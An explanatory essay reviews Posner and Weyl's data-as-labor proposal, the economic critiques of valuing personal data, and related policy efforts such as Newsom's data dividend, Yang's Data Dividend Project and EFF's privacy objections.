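# Posner and Weyl's data-as-labor proposal: its critics and its influence on policy

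## What Posner and Weyl proposed, and the first reviews (2013 to 2018)

Data as labor is the proposal that companies should pay people for the data they contribute online, treating it as work that helps produce digital services and artificial intelligence. Its best-known statement is chapter 5 of *Radical Markets*, a 2018 book by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. The data include search queries, photo tags, reviews, corrected translations and records of what people clicked or skipped. Firms such as Google and Facebook collect this data while people use free services, then use it to target advertising and train software. Posner and Weyl wanted users to organise and bargain with the platforms over a price. The politicians Gavin Newsom, in 2019, and Andrew Yang, in 2020, later promoted similar payments under the name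 "data dividend".

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer who also worked for Microsoft, proposed treating data as labor before Posner and Weyl did, in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* Weyl, Lanier and three other researchers then turned the idea into a short economics paper. Posner did not co-write the paper, but he wrote the book chapter and a newspaper article with Weyl, as well as a few blog posts, one of which contains an argument about custom that the paper only touches on.

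### Lanier's micropayments

In a passage reprinted in Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, Lanier complained that investors would value a company that collected data about people at tens of billions of dollars, but could not imagine that the people who supplied the data had anything valuable to offer. He called these companies "siren servers" and proposed paying contributors a small amount each time somebody used their contribution.

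In *The Future of Work*, Lanier proposed setting the price of a person's data by its marginal value, which is how much worse a service such as a translation program or a robot would perform without that person's data but with everyone else's. People could ask a high price if they wanted privacy or try a lower one if they wanted income. Each payment would be negligible, but Lanier thought billions of them could add up to a basic income.

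Reviewers doubted the arithmetic from the start. In *Jaron Lanier's Strange Fantasy*, Brito (2013) used Lanier's own example of Instagram, which Facebook had bought for $1 billion, and calculated that each user would have received $28 if users had split the entire price. He also argued that people who post for free evidently get something in return. Publishers Weekly's review of *Who Owns the Future?* called the forecast of mass redundancy "incisive and scary" but found the micropayments unconvincing.

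### Two ways of treating data

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, the economics paper by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, came out of the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2018. It called the present arrangement, in which firms collect user data as a free by-product and own what it yields, "data as capital", and contrasted it with data as labor on five points.

| Issue | Data as capital | Data as labor |
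|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Firms own the data, as exhaust from consumption | Users own the data |
| Incentives | The gains go to platforms, to encourage entrepreneurship | The gains go to ordinary users, to encourage more and better data |
| Future of work | AI displaces workers, who fall back on a universal basic income or on jobs AI cannot do | AI raises productivity and creates "data jobs" |
| Self-esteem | People find dignity in leisure or away from the digital economy | People find "digital dignity" in data work |
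| Social contract | Free services in exchange for surveillance | Large institutions check the platforms' power as buyers |

Weyl took the point about self-esteem seriously. In Marketplace's *Should we be getting paid for providing data?* (2018), he looked forward to a world in which alienated young people who play video games would be respected for what they contribute online.

The authors called this contrast too simplistic, because computing power, programmers and entrepreneurs also matter. Users do not create data alone either, since a firm has to track, record and organise what they do. The right share for each depended on details that nobody had measured. In the abstract of the version published by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues (2018), they call for data to count "at least partially" as labor.

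### The argument from monopsony

Machine-learning programs learn from examples that people supply, and a few very large firms do most of the buying. Their size keeps them dominant, because a social network is more useful the more people are on it, and a firm with more data can build better AI. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. Such a buyer can hold the price below what the seller's contribution is worth by buying less, since buying more would mean raising the price on everything it already buys. Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, described this as a monopoly turned upside down.

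Companies usually pay users no money for their data. Posner and Weyl added in their chapter that the users' wage is the value they get from the service. To an economist, this is still a poor wage because it does not vary with the work. A user who carefully corrects a bad translation gets the same free service as one who ignores it.

On this account, firms end up with too little good data. They get users to label data through tools such as reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to screen out bots, or they pay strangers who lack the context to label it well. Records of productive work are the hardest to get, because workers expect pay and their employers guard the files. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues offered this as one possible reason why AI had raised productivity so little by then.

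Posner and Weyl also objected to how the money was divided. Porter (2018), in a friendly early column, *Shouldn't you be paid for your data?*, reported the book's finding that labor received about 5 to 15 percent of income at the largest technology companies, against 80 percent at Walmart. Posner and Weyl warned that if the rest of the economy came to look like those technology companies, labor's overall share could drop from roughly 70 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. They estimated that paying for data might bring a median household of four $20,000 a year, based on assumptions about how large AI would become.

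An obvious difficulty is that one more person's data adds very little once a firm has data from millions. The authors agreed that for any fixed quantity a program has to estimate, the value of extra data eventually falls steeply. But they argued that larger datasets had let machine learning take on harder tasks that were impossible with less data, so returns might fall only slowly, or might rise. That is a reasonable point about data in bulk, which is all that a union bargaining for everyone needs. It does not establish that any single contributor's data is worth much, and Lanier's person-by-person pricing depends on that claim.

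The paper attributed the persistence of this inefficient arrangement to history and vested interest: early internet companies chased users without a business model, people got used to free services, and advertising then made the habit profitable. Posner, in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, put more weight on custom. Nobody thinks amateur softball players in a park may charge spectators, although professionals earn a salary for doing the same thing. Husbands long benefited from their wives' unpaid housework in much the same way, and American universities still underpaid student athletes. Posner called this a "cultural monopsony". The difference matters for policy because, if custom keeps the price at zero, a second Facebook would not pay users either, at least until they came to think of themselves as working.

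### How good was the evidence?

The authors had two pieces of evidence for monopsony, and neither came from a social network or a search engine's ordinary users.

One study looked at Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as labelling images. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly workers there respond to higher pay. They collected records of several hundred thousand batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and checked whether better-paid batches disappeared faster, using machine learning to adjust for differences between the tasks. They also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 1 percent rise in pay increases the work done by about 0.1 percent. In the simplest textbook model, an employer facing that elasticity maximises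 profit by paying about 9 percent of what the work is worth. The paper's 2020 version reported the same elasticity.

This is strong evidence about Mechanical Turk. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues reasoned that if small employers had so much power over pay, Facebook or Google must have far more. That inference is weaker than it looks, because Dube and colleagues' result does not show that having few employers depresses pay. They pointed out that Mechanical Turk has plenty of employers per worker, and thought the most likely cause of employers' power there was workers' personal tastes for particular tasks.

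The second piece of evidence came from a large Microsoft program that gave people loyalty points for searching with Bing. The paper reported "even smaller elasticities" in the number of searches among the program's active users. It gave no figure and described the work as ongoing, and the result covered only people who had already joined.

Both results have a further problem, which the paper did not raise. An elasticity of 0.1 implies that doubling pay would increase the amount of work by only about 7 percent. This fits the claim that users get an unfair share, but not the claim that low pay leaves AI short of data, unless payment improves quality much more than it increases quantity, and neither study measured quality.

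### The data union

Since no single user can credibly threaten to leave Facebook, Posner and Weyl proposed a data union, an organisation that bargains with platforms on behalf of many users and can withhold their data together. In The Jakarta Post's *Should people be paid for sharing their personal data online* (2019), Weyl said that nobody gets fair compensation for their data while everyone else agrees to share theirs for free.

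The union would have three jobs, which Posner and Weyl took from the unions of the industrial age. It would bargain over pay, certify the quality of members' data for buyers, and help members develop their skills and find better-paid data work. An Economist article that Strategic Study India reposted as *What if People Were Paid for Their Data?* (2018) added two mechanisms, reputation scores for members and a system that would track each member's contributions and bill the AI firms that used them.

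A union could strike by simply asking members to stay off Facebook for a day. In a more ambitious version, members would reach their Facebook accounts through the union's own platform, and the union could restrict or shut off the accounts during a dispute. In a 2018 ProMarket interview, Weyl called this "automatic and algorithmic", since the union would not need to persuade anyone to walk out. Anyone who got around the block would be breaking the strike where their friends could see it.

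Such a strike would also be a consumer boycott, because Facebook would lose both the data and the audience it sells to advertisers. Posner and Weyl compared it to car workers who could stop production and also refuse to buy cars. They thought an internet service provider could already organise something similar, though it would have to set itself up as a labor union to avoid antitrust charges. In *Should Facebook users organize a "union"?*, Posner asked whether the result would be "a new dawn or dystopia" and left the legal and technical questions open.

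An organisation that can switch off its members' accounts has considerable power over them. The proposers conceded that data unions "might abuse their authority" and that older unions had brought rigidities, strikes and market power of their own. They judged that the gains would exceed the losses, given that no market in data labor existed. Weyl told ProMarket that he would always prefer to prevent monopsony through antitrust policy, and that unions were the answer only where a natural monopoly made this impossible.

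The paper did not rely on unions alone either. It named three sources of "countervailing power", a phrase from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, and said that all three would have to work together:

- Competition. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft depended less on free user data than Google and Facebook did, and might pay for data in order to catch up in AI. The authors doubted that a start-up could manage it without one of the giants as a partner.
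- Data unions.
- Regulation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was already giving people more control over their data, including the ability to withdraw it or move it to a competitor. Labor law would need adapting to work that people do while enjoying themselves, and Lanier and Weyl floated a "minimum data wage".

Microsoft employed both Lanier and Weyl, and the paper said openly that the company might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers.

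### Privacy after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, shortly before the book appeared, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. On 20 April, Posner (2018) announced in *Data as labor, and the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* that he and Weyl had an op-ed in that day's Wall Street Journal on the data-as-labor model and its implications for privacy.

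BigDataWire's *Momentum Builds for a 'Data Labor Movement'* (2018) quoted Weyl as saying that data, like labor, is "incredibly intimate" and belongs to us. He told Marketplace that he worried much less about Cambridge Analytica than about companies using people's data to build things that would replace or exploit them. Lanier and Weyl had already written that users without bargaining power were "completely unprotected" against invasions of privacy.

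All of this treats lost privacy as the result of a bad bargain. But data as labor is meant to produce more data. Although a user backed by a union could refuse a use she disliked, the scheme as a whole would still pay people to disclose personal information.

### The first reviews

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport was among the first to react, in January 2018. He wrote in *On seriously rethinking the digital economy* that he loved the discussion but was "not fully convinced", and he wanted more formal analysis of whether a class of dignified data workers was feasible.

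*It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense*, a May 2018 post on the economics blog Digitopoly, starts with a monopolist that charges users for a service. If the service is worth $10 to a user and handing over her data costs her $2 in bother and lost privacy, the firm can charge at most $8. If a law then makes the firm pay her $3 for the data, the firm raises its price to $11, and neither is better or worse off.

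For a free service funded by advertising, however, the required payment acts like a minimum wage. It can leave users better off, but it also gives the firm a reason to use less data, which may hurt people who liked having the firm use theirs. Facebook and Google fit this case, so the critique is more favorable to Posner and Weyl than its title suggests. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the critique also omits the possibility that one group's data trains AI products that the firm sells to someone else.

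The economist Arnold Kling hated the book. In *Unloading on Posner and Weyl*, he called its writing atrocious and its title a feint, arguing that Posner and Weyl really wanted "radical despotism", with state power behind their experiments. He said that if they believed paying users would improve social media, they should start a company that did so and let it beat Facebook. His own intuition was that users should pay the companies.

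The charge of despotism applies much more to a compulsory data wage than to a union that people choose to join. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues had already explained that they expected a small rival company to fail because data brings economies of scale. Kling's test is therefore less decisive than he made it sound, since such a company could fail even if the idea were good. But this reply leaves the proposal without an easy way to test it, and Posner and Weyl had no working example to point to.

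By the end of 2018, the blog Nintil had listed eight critics of the book and complained that there were so few. Going by Nintil's summaries, seven of them had written about property, voting, immigration or the book's general philosophy, and only Kling had objected to paying people for their data. Nintil (2018) judged the data labor chapter the weakest part of the book, without giving reasons, and preferred the chapters on property taxes and voting. The economist David Levine later reviewed the book at length in *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl* (Levine, 2020) and found most of its proposals too poorly thought out to act on. Weyl published his own list of the book's failings the same year.

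## Newsom's data dividend and the question of what one person's data is worth (2019)

On 12 February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the new governor of California, said in his first State of the State address that Californians should "share in the wealth that is created from their data". He said he had asked his team to develop a "data dividend" because "your data has value and it belongs to you". He did not say who would pay it, who would receive it or how large it would be. Mehrotra (2019) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits* that Facebook's shares slipped after his remarks.

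### A speech without a plan

Newsom's office gave few clues about what he meant by a data dividend. According to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*, it could have been a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else. His staff pointed to a failed Washington state bill that would have taxed receipts from selling residents' personal data at 3.3 percent.

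By May, three designs were under discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (2019). California could copy Alaska, where oil companies pay part of their revenue to the state and residents share some of the profit. It could tax companies and pass the money on to consumers. Or companies could pay people directly for permission to sell their data. Only direct payment looks much like a wage, since the state could distribute money from a fund or a tax even to people who had contributed no data. The law firm Akin Gump warned its clients in *California’s Governor Signals Potential Threat to Businesses’ Use of Consumer Data* (2019) that a tax would need approval from two-thirds of the legislature or from voters.

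James Steyer, the head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, took credit for suggesting the idea and promised legislation within weeks. His group had been the main campaigner for California's 2018 privacy law. It was still looking for a legislator to carry a dividend bill, according to StateScoop's *On ‘data dividend’ concept, California’s Gov. Newsom searches for workable strategy*. In April, one Senate committee passed a proposal by state senator Henry Stern that would only have set up a joint committee to study a dividend.

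Newsom's office does not appear to have published a plan. Later in 2019 the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *California “Data Dividend” Plan Would Hurt Consumers, Increase Government Power* that he had given "few to none" of the details since the speech. A Los Angeles Times column, *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024), said that nothing had come of the idea. By then Newsom was resisting a "data extract fee" on the largest advertising platforms, which would have raised about $1 billion a year for journalism and schools. He opposed it because he regarded it as a tax, although a tax was one of the designs people had discussed for his data dividend in 2019.

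There is no sign that Newsom got the idea from Posner and Weyl. Mehrotra, KQED and StateScoop all reported on the speech without mentioning either man, and others had already suggested similar ideas. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, had proposed in 2018 that users negotiate together or that a data tax pay into an Alaska-style fund. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had talked of giving consumers a stake of up to 25 percent in the value of their data. The one documented link is Lanier, who by May was meeting state lawmakers to discuss possible models, but advising them after the announcement does not make him the source of the idea.

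Newsom also adopted the idea of paying users for their data, but left out the union that would bargain for them. If the state sets the dividend, users can't hold out for more, so they lack the bargaining power that was the point of Posner and Weyl's proposal.

### $20,000 or $448?

Many people expected the payments to be tiny. Olaf Groth, a technology strategist who was open to the idea of a dividend, told the Los Angeles Times that a small percentage of company revenue, split among so many customers, would probably not matter much to any of them.

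Lanier disagreed, estimating in a September 2019 New York Times opinion piece that a household of four could get around $20,000 a year for its data. Posner and Weyl had given the same figure in 2018.

Will Rinehart, a policy analyst who had already criticised Newsom's plan, checked Lanier's estimate of $20,000 for a household of four on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He calculated that if all four people spent the average hour and a quarter a day on social media, the sum would work out at $10.95 an hour. He also noted that Facebook's revenue in 2018 came to about $112 per user in the United States and Canada. Four users therefore brought in about $448, and Lanier's estimate was about 45 times that amount.

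(KQED passed on a much lower figure from Axios, $7.37 for the average Facebook user, and described it as a year's revenue. It must be a quarter's, since Facebook's profit for 2018 alone came to more than that for each of its two billion or so users.)

Revenue per user is only one way to value data. Rinehart set out four.

| Method | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A firm's revenue or sale price, divided by its users | Facebook, $112 a year; LinkedIn, $260 per monthly active user when Microsoft bought it |
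| Market prices | What buyers pay for people's records | Half a cent for an advertising profile; 47 cents for a student's details from the College Board; $2.60 for a stolen Facebook login |
| Cost | What a firm spends to produce the data | No figure, because data is often a by-product of other work |
| Shadow prices | What people give up, or would pay | About $6,700 a year in forgone wages for time on Facebook; a one-off $1.19 to hide one's location from an app, or $4.05 to hide one's contacts |

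These figures differ so much because they measure different things. The $260 was a price for all of LinkedIn's future profits, not one year's. The $6,700 is an estimate of what Facebook is worth to a user, not what the user's data is worth to Facebook. And the College Board can sell the same name many times, at a price the student has no say in.

Rinehart found two people who had sold their own data. A Wired editor got 0.3 cents for his location, health and Facebook records, and a Dutch student auctioned all his data for €350. The second price is more than 100,000 times the first, so neither is a reliable guide to the going rate.

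Rinehart's explanation for the low prices is more useful than the prices themselves, because it shows that data is often worth a lot to the firm that collected it and almost nothing to anyone else. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, appraisers valued its loyalty program at nearly $1 billion, but the ombudsman expected it to be hard to sell because another company would struggle to absorb it. Rinehart took this as a reason why no thick market for data exists. It is also a reason to distrust outside prices as a guide to what Facebook could afford to pay, and it leaves users with nowhere else to sell, which is roughly Posner and Weyl's complaint.

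The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed any law on the subject. Its analysts Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn argued in March 2019 that compulsory payments would devastate businesses that rely on advertising, probably end many free services, and pay users very little. They also thought such a requirement was paternalistic, since adults can decide for themselves whether to trade data for a service.

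A payment could be ruinous for Facebook and still trivial for each user. Handing over all $112 in revenue per North American user would have left the company with no money to operate and given each user about $2 a week. A smaller payment would not necessarily have been ruinous. A tenth of revenue would have cost Facebook about $11 per North American user, in a year when it made $22 billion in profit.

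### What a firm loses when people leave

Even $112 may overstate what any one person could demand. In the American Action Forum's *A Dive Into Digital Dividends*, Rinehart objected to treating advertising revenue as the value of consumer data. On his blog, he reasoned that revenue per user is an average and does not measure how much one more user adds.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a service has a million users and is worth $1 million a year, an average of $1 per user, and that its value is proportional to the share of its data it keeps, raised to the power 0.1. If the service lost half its data, it would lose only about 7 percent of its value.

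| Who withdraws their data | Value the service loses | Loss per person withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 30 percent of users | about $35,000 | 12 cents |
| 90 percent | about $206,000 | 23 cents |
| 99 percent | about $369,000 | 37 cents |
| Everyone | $1 million | $1 |

If the service paid each user the marginal value of her data, as Lanier had proposed in his early work, it would pay out $100,000 and keep $900,000. The best argument for bargaining collectively is that a union could in principle claim much more, because the service would be worth nothing without anyone's data.

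But a strike by 30 percent of users costs the firm hardly more per striker than one person leaving. Even a strike by 99 percent destroys only 37 cents of value per striker. If data behaves like this, a data union would need nearly every user to join before it could ask for anything near the average value per user.

Posner and Weyl's strike would be more effective than the table suggests, because the strikers would stop visiting the site as well as withhold their data. Suppose the service earns its $1 million from advertising, in proportion to its audience. If 30 percent of users stopped visiting for a year, it would lose $300,000 in advertising revenue, compared with $35,000 from the missing data. Most of the strikers' leverage would then come from being the site's audience rather than from their labor.

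### Do the replies work?

Supporters of data as labor had three replies to the objection that the sums are small.

One argument is that a price set by a monopsony shows only how little the buyer can get away with paying. A later model by Kudva and Aswani (2022), in *When would online platforms pay data dividends?*, gives this some support. In the model, a platform first chooses what to pay users and how much to spend on preventing data breaches. The users, who are all alike, then decide how much data to share. The platform pays for full sharing only if the value users place on their data, plus their expected loss from a breach, is greater than the value they place on the free service. It then pays just enough to cover the difference.

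For example, a user who values her data at $50 and the service at $200, and who expects to lose $20 from breaches, would be paid nothing whether the platform earned $100 or $1,000 from her data. The price is zero because she values the service so highly, so it doesn't show that her data is worthless. A firm may also be able to learn about her from her friends, as a commenter on Digitopoly pointed out, which weakens her bargaining position further.

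This is a good answer to the half-cent profiles, but not to the $112, which was Facebook's total revenue per user and therefore the most that bargaining could have won for users.

To defend Lanier's number, supporters need to argue that advertising revenue leaves out what data is worth for training AI. This is a fair point. If his number rests on assumptions about AI's growth like Posner and Weyl's, comparing it with Facebook's 2018 advertising revenue means comparing a possible future with the present. But that future would have to be very prosperous. Paying everyone in the United States $5,000 would cost about $1.65 trillion a year, which is some thirty times the combined 2018 profits of Google and Facebook, or around 8 percent of the American economy at the time. That is not impossible, but no company in 2019 was earning money on that scale from data.

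Advertising revenue can also overstate what data is worth. Klimes, in *A (Constructive) Critique of Data as Labor*, pointed out that advertisers are buying attention, and data only helps them target their ads. Somebody who never looks at an advertisement is worth nothing to them, however much they know about her. Part of the $112 Facebook earned per North American user was therefore payment for attention rather than data. Klimes worried that a person's data might turn out to be worth only $20 a month, too little to rebuild a middle class or to justify rebuilding the internet. Even that comes to $240 a year, more than twice what Facebook earned per user.

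The remaining reply is that returns to data may fall slowly, or even rise. In the example above, the exponent determines how returns change. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.1, one person leaving would cost the service 50 cents, and a 30 percent strike would cost it 54 cents per striker. If it were 1, each user could claim the full dollar. Above 1, the service could not afford to pay everyone their marginal value, because the payments would total more than the service was worth.

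But changing the exponent only changes how much of the $1 million each user can claim. The total grows only if more data lets AI do new and valuable things, as Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hoped it would. They may well be right, but the argument then depends again on how much money AI will make.

### Who would get the money

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought the marginal value of data was at least measurable, and said they were working on measuring it at Microsoft. They had in mind influence functions, which estimate, without retraining a program, how much its errors would change if one item had been missing from its training data.

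Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, used the same method to simulate who would gain from a dividend. They trained simple classification programs on ten public datasets of 242 to 420,000 training examples. In some datasets, each record described one person, such as a bank customer or heart patient. Two others held Amazon product reviews and Yelp business reviews, and one person could write many of these. The researchers estimated how much each item contributed and divided an imaginary pot of money accordingly.

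Some items make a program worse, so they had to decide what to pay for those. They tried four rules:

- Shift: raise all the scores by the same amount, so that the worst item earns zero.
- Absolute value: pay for any large effect, good or bad, since a harmful item can expose a flaw.
- Clipping: pay nothing for harmful items.
- Binning: pay items above the median twice as much as items below it.

They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, where everyone gets the same amount, to 100, where one person gets everything. American incomes scored 39.1. When each person had supplied one record, the shift rule gave almost equal payments. The absolute-value and clipping rules pushed some scores to around 80, and in one dataset a few people earned 25 to 50 times the average.

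A small number of people write most of the reviews, so even a flat fee per review produced a very unequal result. Adding up each reviewer's effects before applying the shift rule lowered the index to 1.6 or less, because a prolific reviewer's helpful and harmful contributions could cancel out.

Vincent and colleagues also compared groups by age, sex and race in the three datasets that recorded them. The median payment in the worse-paid group averaged 24 percent of the median in the better-paid group under clipping, 56 percent under absolute value and 70 percent under binning. The shift rule produced no gap. In a dataset used to predict income, the absolute value rule paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. These gaps came from differences in characteristics that happened to be informative for the program's predictions, not from harder or better work.

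This evidence concerns how to divide money, not how much there would be to divide, and the programs were far simpler than anything Facebook ran. The method was also unreliable for the neural network, the type of program closest to modern AI. Its estimates for that program correlated at only 0.24 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.93 for the simplest type.

Klimes had expected payments to be unequal for another reason. Recommendation programs learn from what people buy, and a rich person's preferences are worth more to a shop than a poor person's. Rinehart, who agreed with Klimes about little else, also thought a dividend would favor the wealthy.

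Paying everyone the same is the obvious solution, but it gives up one of the main economic reasons for paying at all, which was to get better data. Klimes noted that money improves quality only if the payment depends on quality, and otherwise encourages people to submit large amounts of useless data. Payments that depend on quality will tend to be unequal, and it is not clear how anyone would score a restaurant review, for example, in a way that people could not game.

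The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) favored equality. Newsom had not written a plan, but his speech prompted this independent group of scholars and practitioners to write one. The group called data "collective labor" and cited the simulation as a reason not to pay people individually. It proposed instead to tax companies according to how heavily they depended on personal data, and to spend the money on things like education, public wifi and savings accounts. A new state board would study the data economy and look into cooperatives that could negotiate with platforms for their members.

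The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, developed this into a white paper proposing a per-user tax on the most data-dependent firms, and said it would lobby the legislature. Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht, who helped write the white paper, had also worked on the simulation, where they cited *Radical Markets* and its data unions. This is a documented link between Posner and Weyl and California's debate, though it runs through the people who responded to Newsom's speech rather than Newsom himself.

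## Yang's Data Dividend Project and the objection that privacy is a right (2020 to 2024)

In November 2019 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur running for the Democratic presidential nomination, made payment for data part of his platform. The Yang Campaign's *Yang Unveils Sweeping Tech Policy, Underscores Data as a Property Right* (2019) promised a Digital Bill of Rights that would give people ownership of their data, control over its use and compensation for it. The campaign rejected calls to break up the big technology companies, partly on the grounds that nobody would use the fourth-best search engine. The release did not mention Posner and Weyl, who also thought that large companies were hard to avoid in this business. It promised people property rights in their data rather than a wage for supplying it.

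After leaving the race, Yang announced a nonprofit called Humanity Forward, which would start with a "data dividend" project, according to a story carried by Pulse Uganda. He launched the Data Dividend Project on 22 June 2020.

### An agent for a million people

Yang hoped to sign up a million members within a year, according to Wyrich's *Andrew Yang wants people to get paid for data collected by tech giants*, or by the end of 2020, according to ITBusiness.ca (2020). Members would let the project press for their rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which had taken effect in January 2020. The act let Californians opt out of the sale of their personal information and required companies to reveal more about what they collected. It did not require anyone to pay for data, so the project also wanted laws that would treat data as property.

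Like a data union, the project would have represented many people who had no leverage alone. But Posner and Weyl's union could call a strike, whereas Yang's members could stop a company from selling their data to others, and the company could still collect the data and use it itself. Members also did not have to do anything resembling work, and nobody would have checked the quality of their data.

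Whether data is treated as property or labor affects what people can sign away. An owner can sell a thing outright, while a worker sells her time continually and keeps some protections, such as a minimum wage, whatever her contract says. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that the two ideas are more alike than they seem, because both turn data into something to sell. Lawyers can also relabel one as the other. For example, partners in a limited liability partnership contribute work but take a share of the profits instead of a salary.

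Yang's launch tweet promised to give people back their "data dignity". Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, who included Lanier and Weyl, had written in 2018 that people might find "digital dignity" in data work. The phrases are similar, but no influence is documented. Yang credited nobody, and Wyrich and ITBusiness.ca covered the launch without mentioning Posner, Weyl or Lanier.

Critics said of Yang's plan, as they had of Newsom's, both that it would cost companies too little to matter and that it would cost them too much. Vice's *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Isn't Radical, It's Useless* argued that paying $100 each to a million members, the most generous case he had mentioned, would mean nothing to a company that had shrugged off a $5 billion fine. *Andrew Yang's Plan to Pay You for Your Data Doesn't Add Up*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, estimated that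 paying every American user even $20 a year would cost Facebook about a quarter of its worldwide profit.

The Center also listed companies that had already tried paying people. AllAdvantage, which paid people to surf the web in the late 1990s, did not survive the dotcom crash, and Datacoup and Handshake later faltered. These attempts partly answer Kling's challenge to Posner and Weyl to start such a company themselves. But they tested whether a business can profit by paying individuals, not whether users can win more by bargaining together.

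By that autumn, Yang was chairing the advisory board of the group behind Proposition 24, a ballot measure to strengthen California's privacy law. AdExchanger's *Andrew Yang* reported his prediction that the measure would "sweep the country" if it passed. He now described the project as a way to follow new laws and join class actions. His example was a $650 million settlement in which Facebook was paying Illinois users up to $400 each for misusing scans of their faces. The payments were several times what he had hoped to win for members, but they compensated users for a breach of privacy law rather than paying them for their data.

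In November 2020, Californians passed Proposition 24, which expanded their privacy rights without making data their property. The Data Dividend Project does not appear to have announced reaching a million members or winning them a payment from a technology company.

### Should privacy have a price?

In October 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, came out against data dividends altogether. It argued mainly that privacy is a right, and that a society should no more put a price on it than on free speech. Critics use the term "commodification" for the mistake of turning something into a good for sale when it should not be one.

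EFF also expected the price to be too low, because companies know best what they can earn from data and have every reason to understate it. An Oregon bill on the value of health data would have let companies set that value themselves. A government panel would not help much, since it would have to rely on the companies for information. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, which had no sympathy for EFF's wider case, offered some evidence for this concern. California's rules listed seven ways to value a person's data, plus a catch-all. One method valued an account at $140 and another at a fraction of a cent, and the Center expected companies to choose whichever method gave the lowest value.

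This is a good objection to a dividend whose size the companies control. It is weaker against a data union, which exists to contest the price, but a union would still need to know what the firm earns from its members' data.

Even a well-negotiated price may not reflect the harm caused by selling the data. EFF noted that companies were selling lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as anorexia or depression for $79, or about eight cents a person. The buyer pays according to what it expects to earn from the list, but someone who loses a job because of the list could lose far more.

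EFF also worried that companies could treat privacy as settled once they had paid people a few dollars. *Data as Property?* (2020), an essay in Phenomenal World, gave an example of what a legal data market can permit. US immigration authorities had bought access to a database of phone locations, collected through weather and game apps, and used it to find people to arrest. They might have needed a warrant under a 2018 Supreme Court decision to get the data directly from phone carriers, and buying it from a broker let them avoid that question. Paying the phones' owners would not have protected anyone from arrest, and might have made the trade look more respectable.

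Shoshana Zuboff (2019), a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, objected to companies taking the data without asking, before any question of price. In her account, Google first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. Around 2001, under pressure from investors, it began using them to target advertising as well. She called the data beyond what a service needs "behavioral surplus", and she argued that Google's taking it without asking made users the raw material of the resulting market rather than sellers in it.

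If she is right, paying users would put a price on something the companies had no right to take. But she defined the loss as one of "decision rights", the power to choose what to reveal. A union that could really refuse to supply data would give users back some of that power, so her argument is a stronger objection to the present arrangement than to Posner and Weyl's.

Zuboff doubted that people could refuse, because they depend on the same services for work, school and friendships. She also cited a 2015 survey in which 91 percent of Americans disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting their information. But the question specified collection "without my knowing", so the result does not show what people would think of an offer that disclosed the collection.

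The comparison with free speech also has a problem, because people do take money to keep quiet, for instance when they sign confidentiality agreements. And EFF wanted companies to get opt-in consent before using personal data, which implies that people may give it away. Opponents of payment then have to explain why it is wrong to accept $20 for data that people may share for free. EFF's most persuasive explanation concerned the effect on people who need the money.

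### Who would sell first?

Because a small payment matters most to people with little money, EFF predicted that data dividends would tempt low-income Americans, and often communities of color, to give more data to companies that already used it to discriminate against them. The result would be a society of privacy "haves" and "have-nots".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compared data dividends with discounts for giving up privacy. AT&T, for example, had said it would take $5 to $10 off the phone bills of customers who agreed to see more targeted advertising. EFF considered the dividend and the discount alike because both put a price on data and mainly attract people who cannot afford to refuse.

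This argument would be much weaker if everyone had a comfortable income, so it does not depend on privacy being priceless. It applies equally to dangerous or unpleasant jobs. Governments usually respond to bad jobs with safety rules and minimum pay rather than by banning wages, and supporters of data as labor can propose the same for data. They can also point out that poor people already give up their data in exchange for free services, so forbidding payment would leave them just as exposed and with less money. But cash might persuade poor people to reveal things they now keep to themselves.

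A dividend funded by a tax would also avoid the problem, since nobody would have to disclose anything to qualify. Vice was scornful of Yang but liked the idea of a dividend from company profits, modeled on Alaska's oil payments.

Sellers, rich or poor, might also choose badly because they cannot predict how companies will use their data. Viljoen pointed out that people who tagged their friends in photos in 2009 could not have known that companies would use those photos in 2019 to build facial recognition for the police. Privacy risks accumulate as firms combine data and find new uses for it, so a price that seems fair at the time of sale may later seem too low.

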